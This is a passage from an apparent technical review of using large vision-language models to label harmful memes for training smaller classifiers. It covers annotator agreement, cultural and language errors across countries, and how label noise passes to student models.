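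Whether an object still counts as a baseball bat depends on how recognisable it has to be. In 114 pictures, the annotators saw a stick-like object that they no longer recognised as a bat, but the model labelled 53 of these as a clear bat. Nearly all of the successes in one experiment depended on this distinction, so its success rate was 87.5% by the annotators' labels and 37.5% by the model's. The labels for reflections differed in a similar way: in one set of 85 pictures, the annotator labelled the reflection as gone in 44, and the model in only 16. Errors this one-sided are systematic, and adding borderline examples to the definition would probably fix them.

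Models and human annotators tend to agree more often when the answer is visible in the picture. Given four categories, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the same one as the annotators for 84% of the pictures about sexual content but only 45% of those about harassment. A viewer can see whether someone is clothed, but has to infer whether one person is mocking another.

Merging categories also helps, and raised Kil and colleagues' result from 62.2% to 82.6%. It is reasonable if the student doesn't need the distinction, but their merge would be a bad choice for a platform that wants to remove lingerie photographs, which their rules class as "partial". For counts and grades, it helps to report near misses. Qwen3.6 matched the annotator's count of objects exactly in 72% of Mazur and colleagues' pictures and was within one in 96%.

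Easy images also raise the agreement figure. A quarter of Kil and colleagues' images contained nothing relevant, according to the majority of annotators, and the model labelled nearly all of these the same way. On the rest, its agreement with the annotators was 78%.

GPT-5.2's 92.8% comes from an easier task than labelling memes, because the model had a reference text to compare with each description. It had also written the first drafts of those references, so if it misread a puzzle and the human reviewer didn't notice, it could make the same mistake when judging. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues therefore repeated the judgements with Claude Opus 4.8, which gave the same answer as GPT-5.2 on 97.4% of the descriptions.

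Agreement between models can't replace a human check, because two models can agree with each other and still disagree with people. GPT-5.2 disagreed with people on 75 of the 1,045 descriptions but with Claude on only 27, so Claude agreed with GPT-5.2 on at least 48 of the 75. The people may have been wrong about some of these.

Poppi and colleagues' image labels came from two older classifiers, not from a vision-language model. They marked an image unsafe if either classifier flagged it, which misses fewer unsafe images but produces more false alarms. They report only overall agreement, so it isn't clear which kind of error made up most of the 19% of labels that people disputed.

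### Images on which people disagree

In Foo and Khoo's check, all three workers agreed on whether a comment was safe for only 52.9% of the comments. Unanimity is a demanding standard, because when three people split over two options, one of the three possible pairs still agrees. If every answer was "safe" or "unsafe", two workers agreed on average on 52.9% + 47.1% / 3, or about 69% of comments. The workers could also answer "I don't know", so the true figure may differ. A model would need to match individual workers about 69% of the time to do as well as one of them.

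Foo and Khoo report a much higher match between their models and people, 94.1%. That figure covers only the 3,332 comments (28% of the sample) on which all three workers agreed with each other and all three models did too. These were presumably the easiest comments. If the match on the other 72% were 65%, for example, the overall match would be 73%.

Foo and Khoo conclude that models with good instructions can label subjective material more accurately and consistently than crowd workers. Their results support the consistency claim better than the accuracy claim, because the comparison leaves out the contested comments. They leave the models' accuracy on those comments to future work.

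A team that drops disputed images from its check makes the same omission, and the student will have to classify many such images in use. It is better to report agreement separately for unanimous and split images, and to keep every vote so that others can count them differently. The team also needs a rule for ties. Mazur and colleagues had no majority on 53 of 1,524 items and used the first annotator's label, which can't have changed much at 3% of the total. If there were more ties, asking another annotator would be a fairer way to settle them.

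Annotators may split on a meme because one of them clicked the wrong button, because the definition doesn't cover the case, or because they understand the meme equally well and still disagree about whether it is harmful. To help separate errors from real differences of opinion, a team can give annotators some of the same images again a few weeks later. If people often reverse their own answers, much of the disagreement is noise. If they stick to their answers, asking for their reasons may reveal a gap in the definition or a difference that no definition will remove.

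Calderon and colleagues note that when annotators label hate speech, the one who recognises an offensive remark often belongs to an under-represented group and is outvoted. If a group makes up a tenth of the annotators, a random panel of three includes at least one of its members 27% of the time, but two or more only 2.8% of the time. Even if every member of the group found a meme insulting, the majority label would almost always be "harmless" if the other annotators saw it that way.

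Flagging an image when any one of the three annotators objects would protect such a group better, but it would also flag more harmless images. If each annotator independently flags 5% of harmless images by mistake, a majority vote flags 0.7% of them and the "any one" rule flags 14%.

Omar and colleagues simulated a panel with a larger and a smaller group of annotators, each with its own correct answers. A model that followed the larger group usually passed their test, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the panel. A pass therefore means that the teacher reflects the view most of the annotators share. That may be what the team wants for a classifier that must give one answer per image. Omar and colleagues recommend running the test within each group to find out whether the teacher also reflects the smaller group's view. This requires at least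 three labels per item from each group.

They also offer a stricter version for studies in which the disagreement matters. A model fails this version if it makes the panel agree too much, because that would hide the variation among people.

Passing the test means very little when people hardly agree with each other. Omar and colleagues' margin grows as human agreement falls, and in their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once alpha dropped below 0.1. They advise using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, which excludes two of their own image datasets, both at 0.12. A team in that position should improve the definition or train its annotators better before it evaluates any teacher.

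### Showing people the teacher's answer

People can approve or correct the teacher's labels faster than they can label images from scratch. But an annotator who sees "harmful" beside a borderline meme may accept the label because it is already there, and the resulting agreement would partly measure the teacher's influence. The checks of LlavaGuard and of the data-centre hardware labels both had this weakness. In neither check did people label the same images with and without the suggestions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

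A team can use its own images to measure how much seeing the teacher's labels affects annotators. Suppose half the annotators see the teacher's labels and agree with 88% of them, while the other half work without seeing them and agree with 80%. Seeing the labels accounts for about 8 points of agreement, apart from chance differences between the two halves. Some of that may be real help, if the teacher noticed small print that people had missed. To separate help from undue influence, the team can show wrong labels on a few dozen images and compare how often annotators accept them with how often annotators who see no labels choose the same ones.

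Annotators can also label each image without help first, then see the teacher's label and explanation and change their answer if they wish. The first answers measure agreement without the teacher's influence. The second can supply better reference labels, particularly when the explanation identifies a person or a slang term that the annotator can look up. The team should record both answers, because an annotator who changes an answer after checking a fact has corrected a mistake, but one who gives no reason for the change may only be deferring to the teacher.

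## Cultural and linguistic errors in the labels

A teacher can mislabel a meme from an unfamiliar place for three different reasons:

- It misreads the words in the picture.
- It reads the words correctly but doesn't know the person, place or slang they refer to.
- It understands the meme but applies another society's idea of what is offensive.

Each failure needs a different remedy. To find the cause, a team can take memes that the teacher and local annotators label differently and have the teacher label them again, first with the text typed out, then with a sentence of background as well. If typing out the text changes the label, the teacher probably misread it. If only the background changes the label, the teacher missed the reference. If the disagreement remains after both, it is probably about standards, unless the annotators made a mistake. The team should also repeat the original request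 as a control, because some labels change whenever the teacher answers again.

One meme in the Singapore project portrays students of "ITE West College" as lazy, disliked smokers who play too many video games. ITE is the Institute of Technical Education, a less selective route through Singapore's education system that some people look down on. A teacher model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation could treat the meme as a joke about a few friends. Spelling out the abbreviation would help only a little, because the full name doesn't reveal the prejudice.

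Cao, Wu and colleagues used a list of Singapore abbreviations, but only on the text that their OCR software extracted for the students. GPT-4V received the image without that text. They also didn't mention Singapore in GPT-4V's instructions, although they told the students to make a judgement "in the context of Singapore society".

### The same memes in five countries

Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, measured how often people in different countries disagree about the same meme, and which country's labels the models match best. They collected English memes on 15 topics, such as Islam, feminism and Germany, from a website where users add captions to stock pictures. They kept only memes whose meaning depended on both picture and caption, and left out wordplay because it translates badly. They translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin with Google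 Translate, had two native speakers of each language correct them, and put the new captions on the pictures. This gave them 300 memes in five languages.

They then hired 445 annotators from the US, Germany, Mexico, India and China, who labelled the memes in their own language. At least five people from the matching country labelled each version, and the majority decided its label. All the annotators used the United Nations definition of hate speech.

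On average, two countries gave the same label to 74% of the memes. The US and Germany agreed most often, on 78%, and the US and India least often, on 67%. All five countries agreed on only 44%.

Some of this disagreement is unrelated to nationality, because any two small panels will differ on borderline memes. When the researchers pooled the labels from all the countries and repeatedly drew two random groups of five, the groups agreed on 79% of memes on average. Nationality therefore accounts for roughly 5 percentage points of the disagreement on average, and 12 between the US and India. The US and Germany agreed about as often as two random groups.

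Seven people with ties to both the US and India explained why people in the two countries had judged particular memes differently. About 54% of the reasons concerned social norms or sensitivity about minorities, and 31% concerned historical and political context or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Ambiguity accounted for 10% and language errors for 5%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about standards, but nearly a third came from a lack of background knowledge, which can affect people as easily as models.

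For example, only the German annotators considered a meme with the caption "just in time for new year in cologne" hateful. The caption refers to New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne, which led to about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and a national argument about refugees. Someone who has never heard of that night has little reason to object to the caption.

The researchers gave the memes to five large models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tested every model in all five languages, with and without the caption typed out in the request, for 50 settings in total. The models matched the US labels best in 42 settings and the Indian labels worst in 30. The table gives GPT-4o's results on the English memes, next to those of a hypothetical model that never flags anything.

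| Country | Memes labelled hateful | GPT-4o's agreement with the labels | Agreement of a model that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 51% | 75.8% | 49% |
| Germany | 59% | 72.2% | 41% |
| Mexico | 55% | 69.2% | 45% |
| China | 63% | 68.7% | 37% |
| India | 60% | 63.1% | 40% |

US annotators flagged the fewest memes, so a model that rarely flags memes would agree with them most, even if it had learned nothing about American culture. This could explain part of the gap between GPT-4o's agreement with US annotators and its agreement with Indian annotators, but probably not all of it. If a low flagging rate were the only cause, GPT-4o should have agreed with Mexican annotators more than German ones, and with Indian annotators more than Chinese ones.

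GPT-4o's score of 63.1% on the Indian labels looks less poor given that the American annotators' majority labels matched the Indian ones on only 67% of the memes.

Giving the models the caption as typed text improved results in every language except English, which suggests that they had trouble reading the other languages in the images. InternVL2, a downloadable model, matched the US labels on 48% of the Hindi memes when it had to read the caption from the image, and on 59% when it was given the typed caption. The Singapore team had assumed that GPT-4V could read memes well enough without typed captions.

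The researchers tried two simple remedies for the difference in standards, and neither worked. Writing the instructions in the local language did not reliably improve how well GPT-4o or Qwen2-VL matched the local labels. With Hindi instructions, Qwen2-VL's agreement with the Indian labels rose by 5 points, but its agreement with the German and Chinese labels rose by even more. The change seems to have improved its labelling in general rather than adapted it to Indian standards. Adding the country's name to the instructions generally lowered accuracy. GPT-4o lost 2.0 points on the German labels and 2.7 on the Indian ones, although drops of this size could be chance.

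These models date from 2024, so a current teacher might do better on the same memes. But the memes began as English jokes from one website, and a teacher might do worse on memes that people in India or Mexico wrote for each other, since those would contain more slang, wordplay and local references.

### Native memes in six languages

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, tested seven general models on existing collections of Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish memes, keeping each collection's original labels. They gave the models instructions in English and in the local language. They also tried adding one example of each label, which native speakers had chosen as typical of their meme culture. The table gives the average macro-F1 over the six languages.

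| Model | English instructions | Local instructions | English, with examples | Local, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| CogVLM2, Chinese version | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| CogVLM2, English version | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
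| InstructBLIP | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The abstract recommends both local-language instructions and local examples, but the results support the examples much more strongly. Without examples, switching to the local language lowered the average score of five of the seven models. Adding examples to the local-language instructions raised the score of all seven. Every model also scored higher with both than with English instructions without examples, though the gain was less than 0.02 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model.

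When the instructions for Arabic memes changed from English to Arabic, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 0.66 to 0.32, and the share of harmless memes it flagged rose from 22% to 57%. Wang, Ren and colleagues think individual strong words in Arabic set off the model's safety training even in innocent contexts. Giving the model examples cut the false alarms to 10% but raised the share of hateful memes it missed from 7% to 36%. For Italian memes, instructions in Italian improved its score from 0.70 to 0.74, so the best language for the instructions can vary even for one model.

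The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest, since local instructions alone helped little in either. They also answer different questions. Bui and colleagues had people in five countries judge the same memes, so they could compare a model's agreement with each country's standard. Wang, Ren and colleagues used different memes and a different definition of hate for each language, and had no American labels for the Arabic or Bengali memes. They could measure how well a model matched local labels, but a low score could come from unclear text or an unusual definition as easily as from the model applying an American standard. Their study has the advantage that most of its memes came from the communities concerned.

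The German results deserve less weight than the others. The researchers say the German memes come from *Multi3Hate*, whose memes were originally in English. The collection has only 179 memes, and the test probably used about 19 of them, because the leading models' error rates differ in steps of about one eighth and one eleventh. Llama 4 Maverick's German score rose from 0.37 to 0.72 when the English instructions included examples, but that rise may reflect changed answers on only a few memes.

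Wang, Ren and colleagues also used Google Translate to put each caption into the other languages, and every model did best with the original. In one Arabic meme, a partner complains during an argument, "You made me hate girls." In colloquial Arabic this is an exaggeration, close to "you've put me off dating", but the literal English looks like hatred of women, and the researchers report that it led to a false alarm. Translation can also hide hate, as in Bengali, where it often removed the signs of sarcasm and left a bland statement.

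Their test may overstate the harm from translation, because they left the text inside the picture in the original language. A model given an English caption still received an image containing Arabic words, and the mismatch may have caused errors. In the Singapore project, extracting and translating the text raised the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT, which reads text in images poorly, by 8 points. Adding the translation beside the original text would keep the information in both.

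### Arabic memes and more recent models

*AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test with newer models. Three trained native speakers labelled 5,000 Arabic memes from four social media sites. On 1,000 of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 46% of the hateful memes, GPT-5 detected 28% and Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 10%. Their overall accuracies were 77%, 74% and 69%, but labelling every meme harmless would have scored 66%.

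The researchers also read some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations. When the model missed a hateful meme, it had usually recognised the picture and read the Arabic dialect correctly, but mistaken a sectarian or misogynistic attack for satire. Better text recognition would therefore not have helped this model much. Its false alarms included crude jokes in dialect that the annotators had judged offensive but not hateful.

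GPT-4o-mini flagged too many Arabic memes when its instructions were in Arabic, while these newer models flagged too few. The direction of the error depends on the model and the instructions, so a team can't correct cultural errors by making every teacher stricter or more lenient.

Moderation tools can do worse than general models. *Detecting Hope, Hate, and Emotion in Arabic Textual Speech and Multi-modal Memes* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2025) reports a macro-F1 of 51 for OpenAI's moderation service on Arabic memes, compared with 72 for GPT-4o-mini. The service's hate category handled only text, which probably explains much of the gap. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 2,100 human-labelled Arabic memes raised its score from 61 to 76. Some of that gain may come from a change of prompt, because the model was tested before training with a longer prompt that included an instruction to flag almost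 anything derogatory.

None of these studies covers the models released in late 2026. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested models from earlier that year, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 354 memes from HarMeme, and concluded that they do not fully solve the task, even though HarMeme's subjects are largely American. A team using a newer model as the teacher will have to measure that model's cultural errors itself.

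In *Pothen*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed nine models photographs of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty and asked where each came from. The models named the right culture for 44% to 65% of the objects, with GPT-5.4-mini at 59% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 53%.

The models' mistakes tended to reflect an object's style. GPT-4.1-mini called an American butter dish from 1885 European, Qwen-VL-Max called it Japanese and Pixtral-12B called it Chinese. Western bias doesn't explain this pattern, and eight of the nine models gave the most complete answers about objects from East Asia. A teacher model that relies on resemblance could similarly label a meme harmless when it contains a local insult, because its picture and layout are those of a familiar joke.

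### The Tamil memes

Tamil is one of Singapore's four official languages, and the two Singapore projects handled it in opposite ways. Cao, Zhang and colleagues, who built the contest's leading system, found GPT-4V strong in English, Chinese and Malay but "notably weaker" in Tamil, probably because there is less Tamil online. They do not report an error rate.

GPT-4V labeled only English memes, so its errors in Tamil stayed out of the training labels. But the system depended on OCR software that the researchers had trained on artificial images, and on a Tamil-to-English model trained on ChatGPT's translations. A mistake at either step would reach the classifier as if it were part of the meme. The translation model could also have picked up ChatGPT's weaknesses in Tamil.

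The contest team also hoped that what their system learned from English memes would carry over to Tamil ones. Results from Wang, Ren and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Their small classifiers, each trained on one language, did well on closely related languages, such as Spanish and Italian, but poorly on distant ones. The contest system's language model was much larger, though, so it may have transferred better.

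Cao, Wu and colleagues included nearly 3,000 Tamil memes in their training data. People had labelled these as "troll" or "not troll", using a definition of trolling that the team considered close to its own definition of harm. But the memes came from the social media and private messages of people in India, whose standards might differ from Singapore's. The team therefore had GPT-4V label the memes without giving it the human labels.

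Their concern was reasonable. If GPT-4V had received the Indian labels as hints, it would probably have written explanations to support them, and the student would have learned an Indian standard presented as a Singaporean one. Without the hints, though, nobody who could read Tamil influenced the labels. GPT-4V could misread the text or miss the reference, and its judgments of what is offensive didn't necessarily match Singaporean standards either. The team also chose not to use human labels from American collections such as HarMeme, to which the same objection applies.

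The Indian labels would have been more useful for comparison with GPT-4V's. Where the two agreed, the label was probably safe to use, although both could still differ from a Singaporean view. Tamil speakers in Singapore could have judged a sample of the labels that differed fairly cheaply.

The students' scores could not have revealed a problem with Tamil, because the team did not break them down by language.

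### Whether the student inherits these errors

The studies above show that large models make cultural errors, but they don't directly test whether a student model learns them. Bui and colleagues tested large and small models without further training. Wang, Ren and colleagues trained some small classifiers, but on human labels. The student models in the Singapore project did learn from GPT-4V, but the project had no independent labels, so the errors they copied can't be counted.

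Pangakis and Wolken's text classifiers tended to over-flag when trained on GPT-4's labels, but not when trained on labels written by people. This is the closest direct evidence in the studies covered so far, though it shows that a student model learned its teacher's general bias, not a cultural misunderstanding.

The rest is inference. If a teacher model labels nearly every joke about ITE students harmless, training would push the student model to do the same, but it can learn this pattern only if it can recognise such jokes. A student model that can't read Tamil wouldn't copy a subtle error about Tamil slang, and would probably make cruder errors of its own.

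A team could test this directly by training two identical students on the same 2,000 Tamil memes, one with the teacher's labels and the other with labels from Tamil-speaking Singaporeans, then comparing them on new memes that other Tamil speakers had labelled. If only the first student missed the kinds of insult that the teacher misses, the teacher's labels would be the likely cause.

Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues published about 66,000 memes with labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro alongside their human-labelled ones. The model marked 580 of them as hateful. They warn that nobody has checked these labels, and they did not train a student on them. If Gemini 3.1 Pro detects only 46% of hateful Arabic memes, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and all 580 flags are correct, then a student would be trained on about 690 hateful memes labelled as harmless and only 580 labelled as hateful.

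### Remedies

Local annotators are the most reliable remedy, and a team can save money by sending them mainly the memes whose labels are most doubtful. These include memes in a language the teacher handles poorly, memes about a group whose members dispute the labels, and memes whose label changes when the team gives the teacher the typed-out text or background information. The annotators also need to check a random sample of the other memes, because the teacher can be consistently wrong about memes that show none of these signs.

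"Local" should mean the community that the classifier will serve. Tamil speakers in Chennai can read a Tamil meme from Singapore but may not know what ITE is. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that a country is only a rough stand-in for a culture, and India alone has thousands of ethnic and tribal groups. They also ran out of annotators living in India and China, and had to accept people who had moved abroad.

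Giving the model local examples takes fewer resources, and it helped in both studies that tried it, but the choice and number of examples matter. Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B labelled memes similar to the one it had to classify. Its macro-F1 was 0.64 with no examples, 0.57 with one, 0.67 with three and 0.71 with five. Five random examples gave only 0.65. Wang, Ren and colleagues used the same examples throughout and acknowledge that others might have worked less well.

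Even with five good examples, Qwen3-VL-8B found only 45% of the hateful memes. Training it on 3,500 human-labelled memes raised that to 66% and gave it a macro-F1 of 0.77, higher than every large model in the comparison. The researchers paid about $4,000 for labels on 5,000 memes, or 80 cents each, while GPT-4V's labels in the Singapore project cost 1.7 cents each. For Arabic hate, the human labels would probably have been the better purchase, because the cheaper model labels would have missed at least half of the hateful memes.

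A team that serves several communities can also store a separate label for each, so that a meme might be labeled harmful in Germany and harmless in Mexico. The student then receives the name of the community along with the image. The countries' labels would differ for 56% of the *Multi3Hate* memes. Ordinary memes would need separate labels much less often, since Bui and colleagues chose sensitive topics and balanced the set between hateful and harmless examples. The separate labels should come from people, because the experiment with country names suggests that asking a teacher to judge "as someone in India" would produce labels that look local but fit Indian opinion no better.

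Reporting results by language takes little extra work once the human labels exist, and it can reveal errors that are not visible in an average. Tamil memes make up about 2.6% of the Singapore collection. If GPT-4V agreed with people on 90% of the other memes but only 60% of the Tamil ones, its overall agreement would still be 89.2%. Measuring agreement on Tamil memes would require a separate sample. With 100 memes, the 95% interval around 60% would run from about 50% to 70%, which is wide but enough to show that agreement is lower than on the other memes.

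### One standard or several

These remedies assume that local opinion should decide, which some people would dispute. The strongest reason for a single standard is that a local majority can be the source of the prejudice. In *Multi3Hate*, US and Chinese annotators agreed on only 42% of the memes about transgender people, though there were few such memes. If a platform follows each country's majority, a transgender user's protection will depend on where they live. A single standard is also easier to explain and audit.

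The case for local standards is that a supposedly universal standard usually reflects a particular culture. If nobody chooses a standard deliberately, the labels will follow the one the teacher model learned in training, which the 2024 results suggest would be closer to American opinion than to Indian. Moderation based on such a standard can remove an Arabic speaker's harmless complaint about dating and leave up a caption that Germans recognise as an attack on refugees. Wang, Ren and colleagues assume no universal definition of hate and measure models against each community's own labels.

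A shared definition doesn't ensure that annotators from different countries will agree. In *Multi3Hate*, Bui and colleagues gave all annotators the same definition, but the countries agreed on only 74% of memes. Within each country, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.39 and 0.47. Supporters of a single standard could argue that the definition was too short and the annotators had too little training. Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues wrote detailed guidelines, trained their three annotators over several rounds and reached a kappa of 0.91 on whether a meme was hateful. But all three were native Arabic speakers, so the result doesn't show that the same training would help Americans and Indians agree.

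Detailed rules can settle some disputes, such as whether an insult to a political movement counts as hate, but an annotator in Ohio can't learn from them what happened in Cologne. Even a platform with one standard therefore needs local people to explain what a meme means before anyone applies the rule. Local standards are also hard to apply because memes cross borders. A platform that stores a label for each country still has to decide which label applies when someone in Mexico posts a meme that people in Germany will see.

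## Training the small model on imperfect labels

Once a team has its labels, it has to choose a student model. The choice affects how much compute training takes, whether the student can learn from explanations, and how closely it copies the teacher's mistakes.

### Three kinds of student

The classifier that needs the least compute to train is a small network that takes its input features from a frozen image model, like the one in Modeling Collaborator. With 512 numbers per image from CLIP and three layers of 128 units, it has about 100,000 parameters, so training usually takes minutes on an ordinary computer. But it can't learn from details that the frozen model discards, such as small print.

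A team can instead train the image model itself, which typically has tens or hundreds of millions of parameters. This usually takes hours on a graphics card. The student can learn to detect new visual details, but it also has more capacity to memorise wrong labels. A student that takes only images will probably read captions poorly, so for memes the team may need to add OCR and a text model.

The third option is a small vision-language model, like the student models the Singapore team trained. A model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 GB of memory before training starts. Even with LoRA, the team used four graphics cards for five hours.

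| Student | What trains | Typical training cost | Use of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network on frozen features | About 100,000 parameters | Minutes, no graphics card | Categories only |
| Fine-tuned image model | Tens or hundreds of millions | Hours on one card | Categories only |
| Small vision-language model | Added LoRA matrices, or billions of parameters | Hours on several cards | Categories and prose |

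"Categories" here means structured parts of an explanation, such as the group a meme attacks. An image classifier can have extra outputs for these during training, and the team ignores them afterward. Only the vision-language model can learn to write the explanation.

Short explanations may be enough to improve a small model. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a text model, to recognise harmful requests to chatbots. Its F1 was 0.668 when trained to write only the label and 0.750 when trained to first write a sentence about what the user wanted. People wrote the training sentences, which had a median length of 11 words. The version that wrote this sentence took about 5 milliseconds per request, compared with 25 for one that also wrote out its reasoning. In the meme studies, simply adding explanations lowered the score, but those explanations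 were mostly longer and written by models.

### How labelling errors change what the student learns

Let q be the true probability that an image is harmful. For a disputed meme, this could be the share of people who would call it harmful. Let m be the teacher's miss rate (the probability that it labels a harmful image harmless) and f its false-alarm rate (the probability that it labels a harmless image harmful).

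An image can receive the label "harmful" in two ways. Either it is harmful and the teacher catches it, which has probability (1 − m)q, or it is harmless and the teacher raises a false alarm, which has probability f(1 − q). The student therefore learns the sum:

q′ = (1 − m)q + f(1 − q) = (1 − m − f)q + f

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives this formula for error rates that can differ from image to image. The derivation requires m + f to be below 1. At exactly 1, the teacher is as likely to flag a harmless image as a harmful one, so its labels contain no information.

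The table assumes that the student flags an image when q′ is above 0.5.

| Teacher's errors | What the student learns | q′ for an image with q = 0.9 | Student flags images with q above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | q | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| m = 0.2, f = 0.2 | 0.6q + 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| m = 0.4, f = 0.05 | 0.55q + 0.05 | 0.545 | 0.82 |
| m = 0.7, f = 0 | 0.3q | 0.27 | It flags nothing |

When m and f are equal and below 0.5, the student is less confident but its decisions don't change. Menon and colleagues show that this holds even if some images have higher error rates than others, as long as the two rates are equal for each image. But the decisions stay the same only with a cut-off of 0.5. Suppose a platform wants to flag every image with q above 0.2. With 20% errors both ways, it needs a cut-off of 0.32 on q′. If it leaves the cut-off at 0.2, it will flag nearly everything, because even an image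 with no chance of being harmful has a q′ of 0.2.

Label errors that are equally common across classes can also magnify the effect of imperfect training. At a 40% error rate, Menon and colleagues' bound allows a student's shortfall against the true labels to be up to five times its shortfall against the noisy ones.

In the third row, the teacher misses much more than it wrongly flags, so the student flags only images that are almost certainly harmful. Lowering the cut-off to 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.325 corrects this. The student still ranks images correctly, because q′ rises whenever q does, so with enough data its AUROC need not fall. In practice, a team can skip the formula and choose the cut-off that works best on human-labelled images it has set aside.

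The error in the last row is much harder to correct if it affects only part of the collection. Suppose the teacher misses 70% of harmful memes in one dialect and raises no false alarms there, but elsewhere mislabels 10% of harmful memes and 10% of harmless ones. The right cut-off for the dialect is 0.15, but using it everywhere would flag any meme outside the dialect with q above about 0.06. The ranking is also wrong, because a dialect meme with q = 0.9 scores 0.27, while a meme outside the dialect with q = 0.3 scores 0.34. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking can stay correct when errors are most common on borderline images, but the errors in this example also fall on clear cases.

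More data of the same kind doesn't help. With 100 dialect memes like the one with q = 0.9, the student's estimate of q′ will usually fall between about 0.18 and 0.36. With 10,000, the range narrows to between about 0.26 and 0.28, but the student's answer is still wrong. A separate cut-off for the dialect could work, but the team would need a way to detect the dialect and enough local labels to set the cut-off.

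Two of the derivation's three main assumptions are that the student has enough data and flexibility to learn q′ accurately and that it can recognise the dialect. A student that can't recognise the dialect will treat memes in that dialect like all the others. If they make up 5% of the harmful memes, the overall miss rate is 13%. The student may then catch some dialect memes that the teacher would miss, as long as the picture or layout shows that they are harmful.

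The formula also treats each error as a random flip. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that a teacher model's errors aren't random, because its label for a given image is either right or wrong. The rates m and f then describe a group of images that the student treats alike. If the student can separate the memes the teacher misses from the ones the teacher catches, the student will learn to copy the teacher exactly.

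### When a student can beat its teacher

Lang and colleagues explain how a student can correct its teacher's mistakes. Suppose a collection contains 20 versions of one hateful meme, and the teacher mislabels three because the caption is blurred. A student that gives similar images similar labels can't reproduce those three mistakes without also getting some of the other 17 wrong. Training favours the label that fits most of the group, so the student labels all 20 correctly.

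This works only if most of the similar images have correct labels and the student can't easily fit the incorrect ones. Lang and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a teacher that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly and learn nothing about other reviews. A simple classifier that uses sentence embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together, does better than the rule and can judge reviews that contain neither word.

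A small network on frozen features may therefore correct some errors that a larger student would memorise. In the dialect example, however, the teacher mislabels most harmful memes. Most of the images similar to a missed meme are also mislabelled, so training on them does not correct the teacher's error.

### Evidence from text classifiers

The best comparisons of machine and human training labels use text. Pangakis and Wolken's 14 tasks came from password-protected archives, so GPT-4 had probably not been trained on the answers. The median F1 gap between students trained on GPT-4's labels and those trained on human labels was 0.039. The table gives medians for each student after training on 1,000 labels.

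| Student | Labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Human | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| BERT | GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| DistilBERT | Human | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| DistilBERT | GPT-4 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa | Human | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| RoBERTa | GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

GPT-4's own precision was 0.51 and its recall was 0.80, so BERT's balance of errors closely matched GPT-4's. Going by these medians, GPT-4 wrongly flagged very roughly a tenth of the texts that didn't belong to a category. If those false alarms had been random, q′ for a clearly negative text would have been about 0.1, and a well-trained student would not have reproduced them. BERT's low precision suggests that many of the false alarms were on recognisable kinds of text, which BERT could learn. Pangakis and Wolken recommend GPT-4's labels mainly for tasks where finding every case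 matters more than avoiding false alarms.

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, found larger drops in performance with weaker teachers. They trained RoBERTa students on labels from two small Qwen2.5 models. On film reviews, the students did nearly as well as a model trained on human labels. On tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, macro-F1 fell from 75.2 with human labels to 65.2 with the 3-billion-parameter teacher and 56.5 with the larger, 7-billion-parameter one. Both teachers and their students did badly on the rarer categories.

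The students were also less stable. When Lu and Smith trained on political manifestos five times, 82% of predictions stayed the same across runs with human labels, but only 30% did with the larger teacher's labels. A user whose post falls in the other 70% could get a different decision when the team retrains the model.

The students stopped improving early as their training sets grew, as did Lobandi and colleagues' hardware classifier. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting a student's error into two parts: the difference between the teacher's labels and the truth, and the difference between the student's predictions and those labels. Adding training data reduces only the second part.

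Wrong labels appear to matter little in Ferrao and colleagues' relabelling experiment. They took 1,275 requests from WildGuardMix, an existing safety dataset, and had people label them again without seeing the original labels. The new label differed for 27.5% of requests. They then trained a student on each set of labels, keeping everything else the same. F1 rose only from 0.800 to 0.811 with the new labels, and to 0.822 when they added the human-written sentences about what the user wanted.

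I think the choice of requests explains much of this. Ferrao and colleagues picked borderline requests, which other classifiers had given a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Their annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.55. If the two labels were about equally common, two annotators would disagree on about 22% of requests, so a second set of human labels would have changed nearly as many answers.

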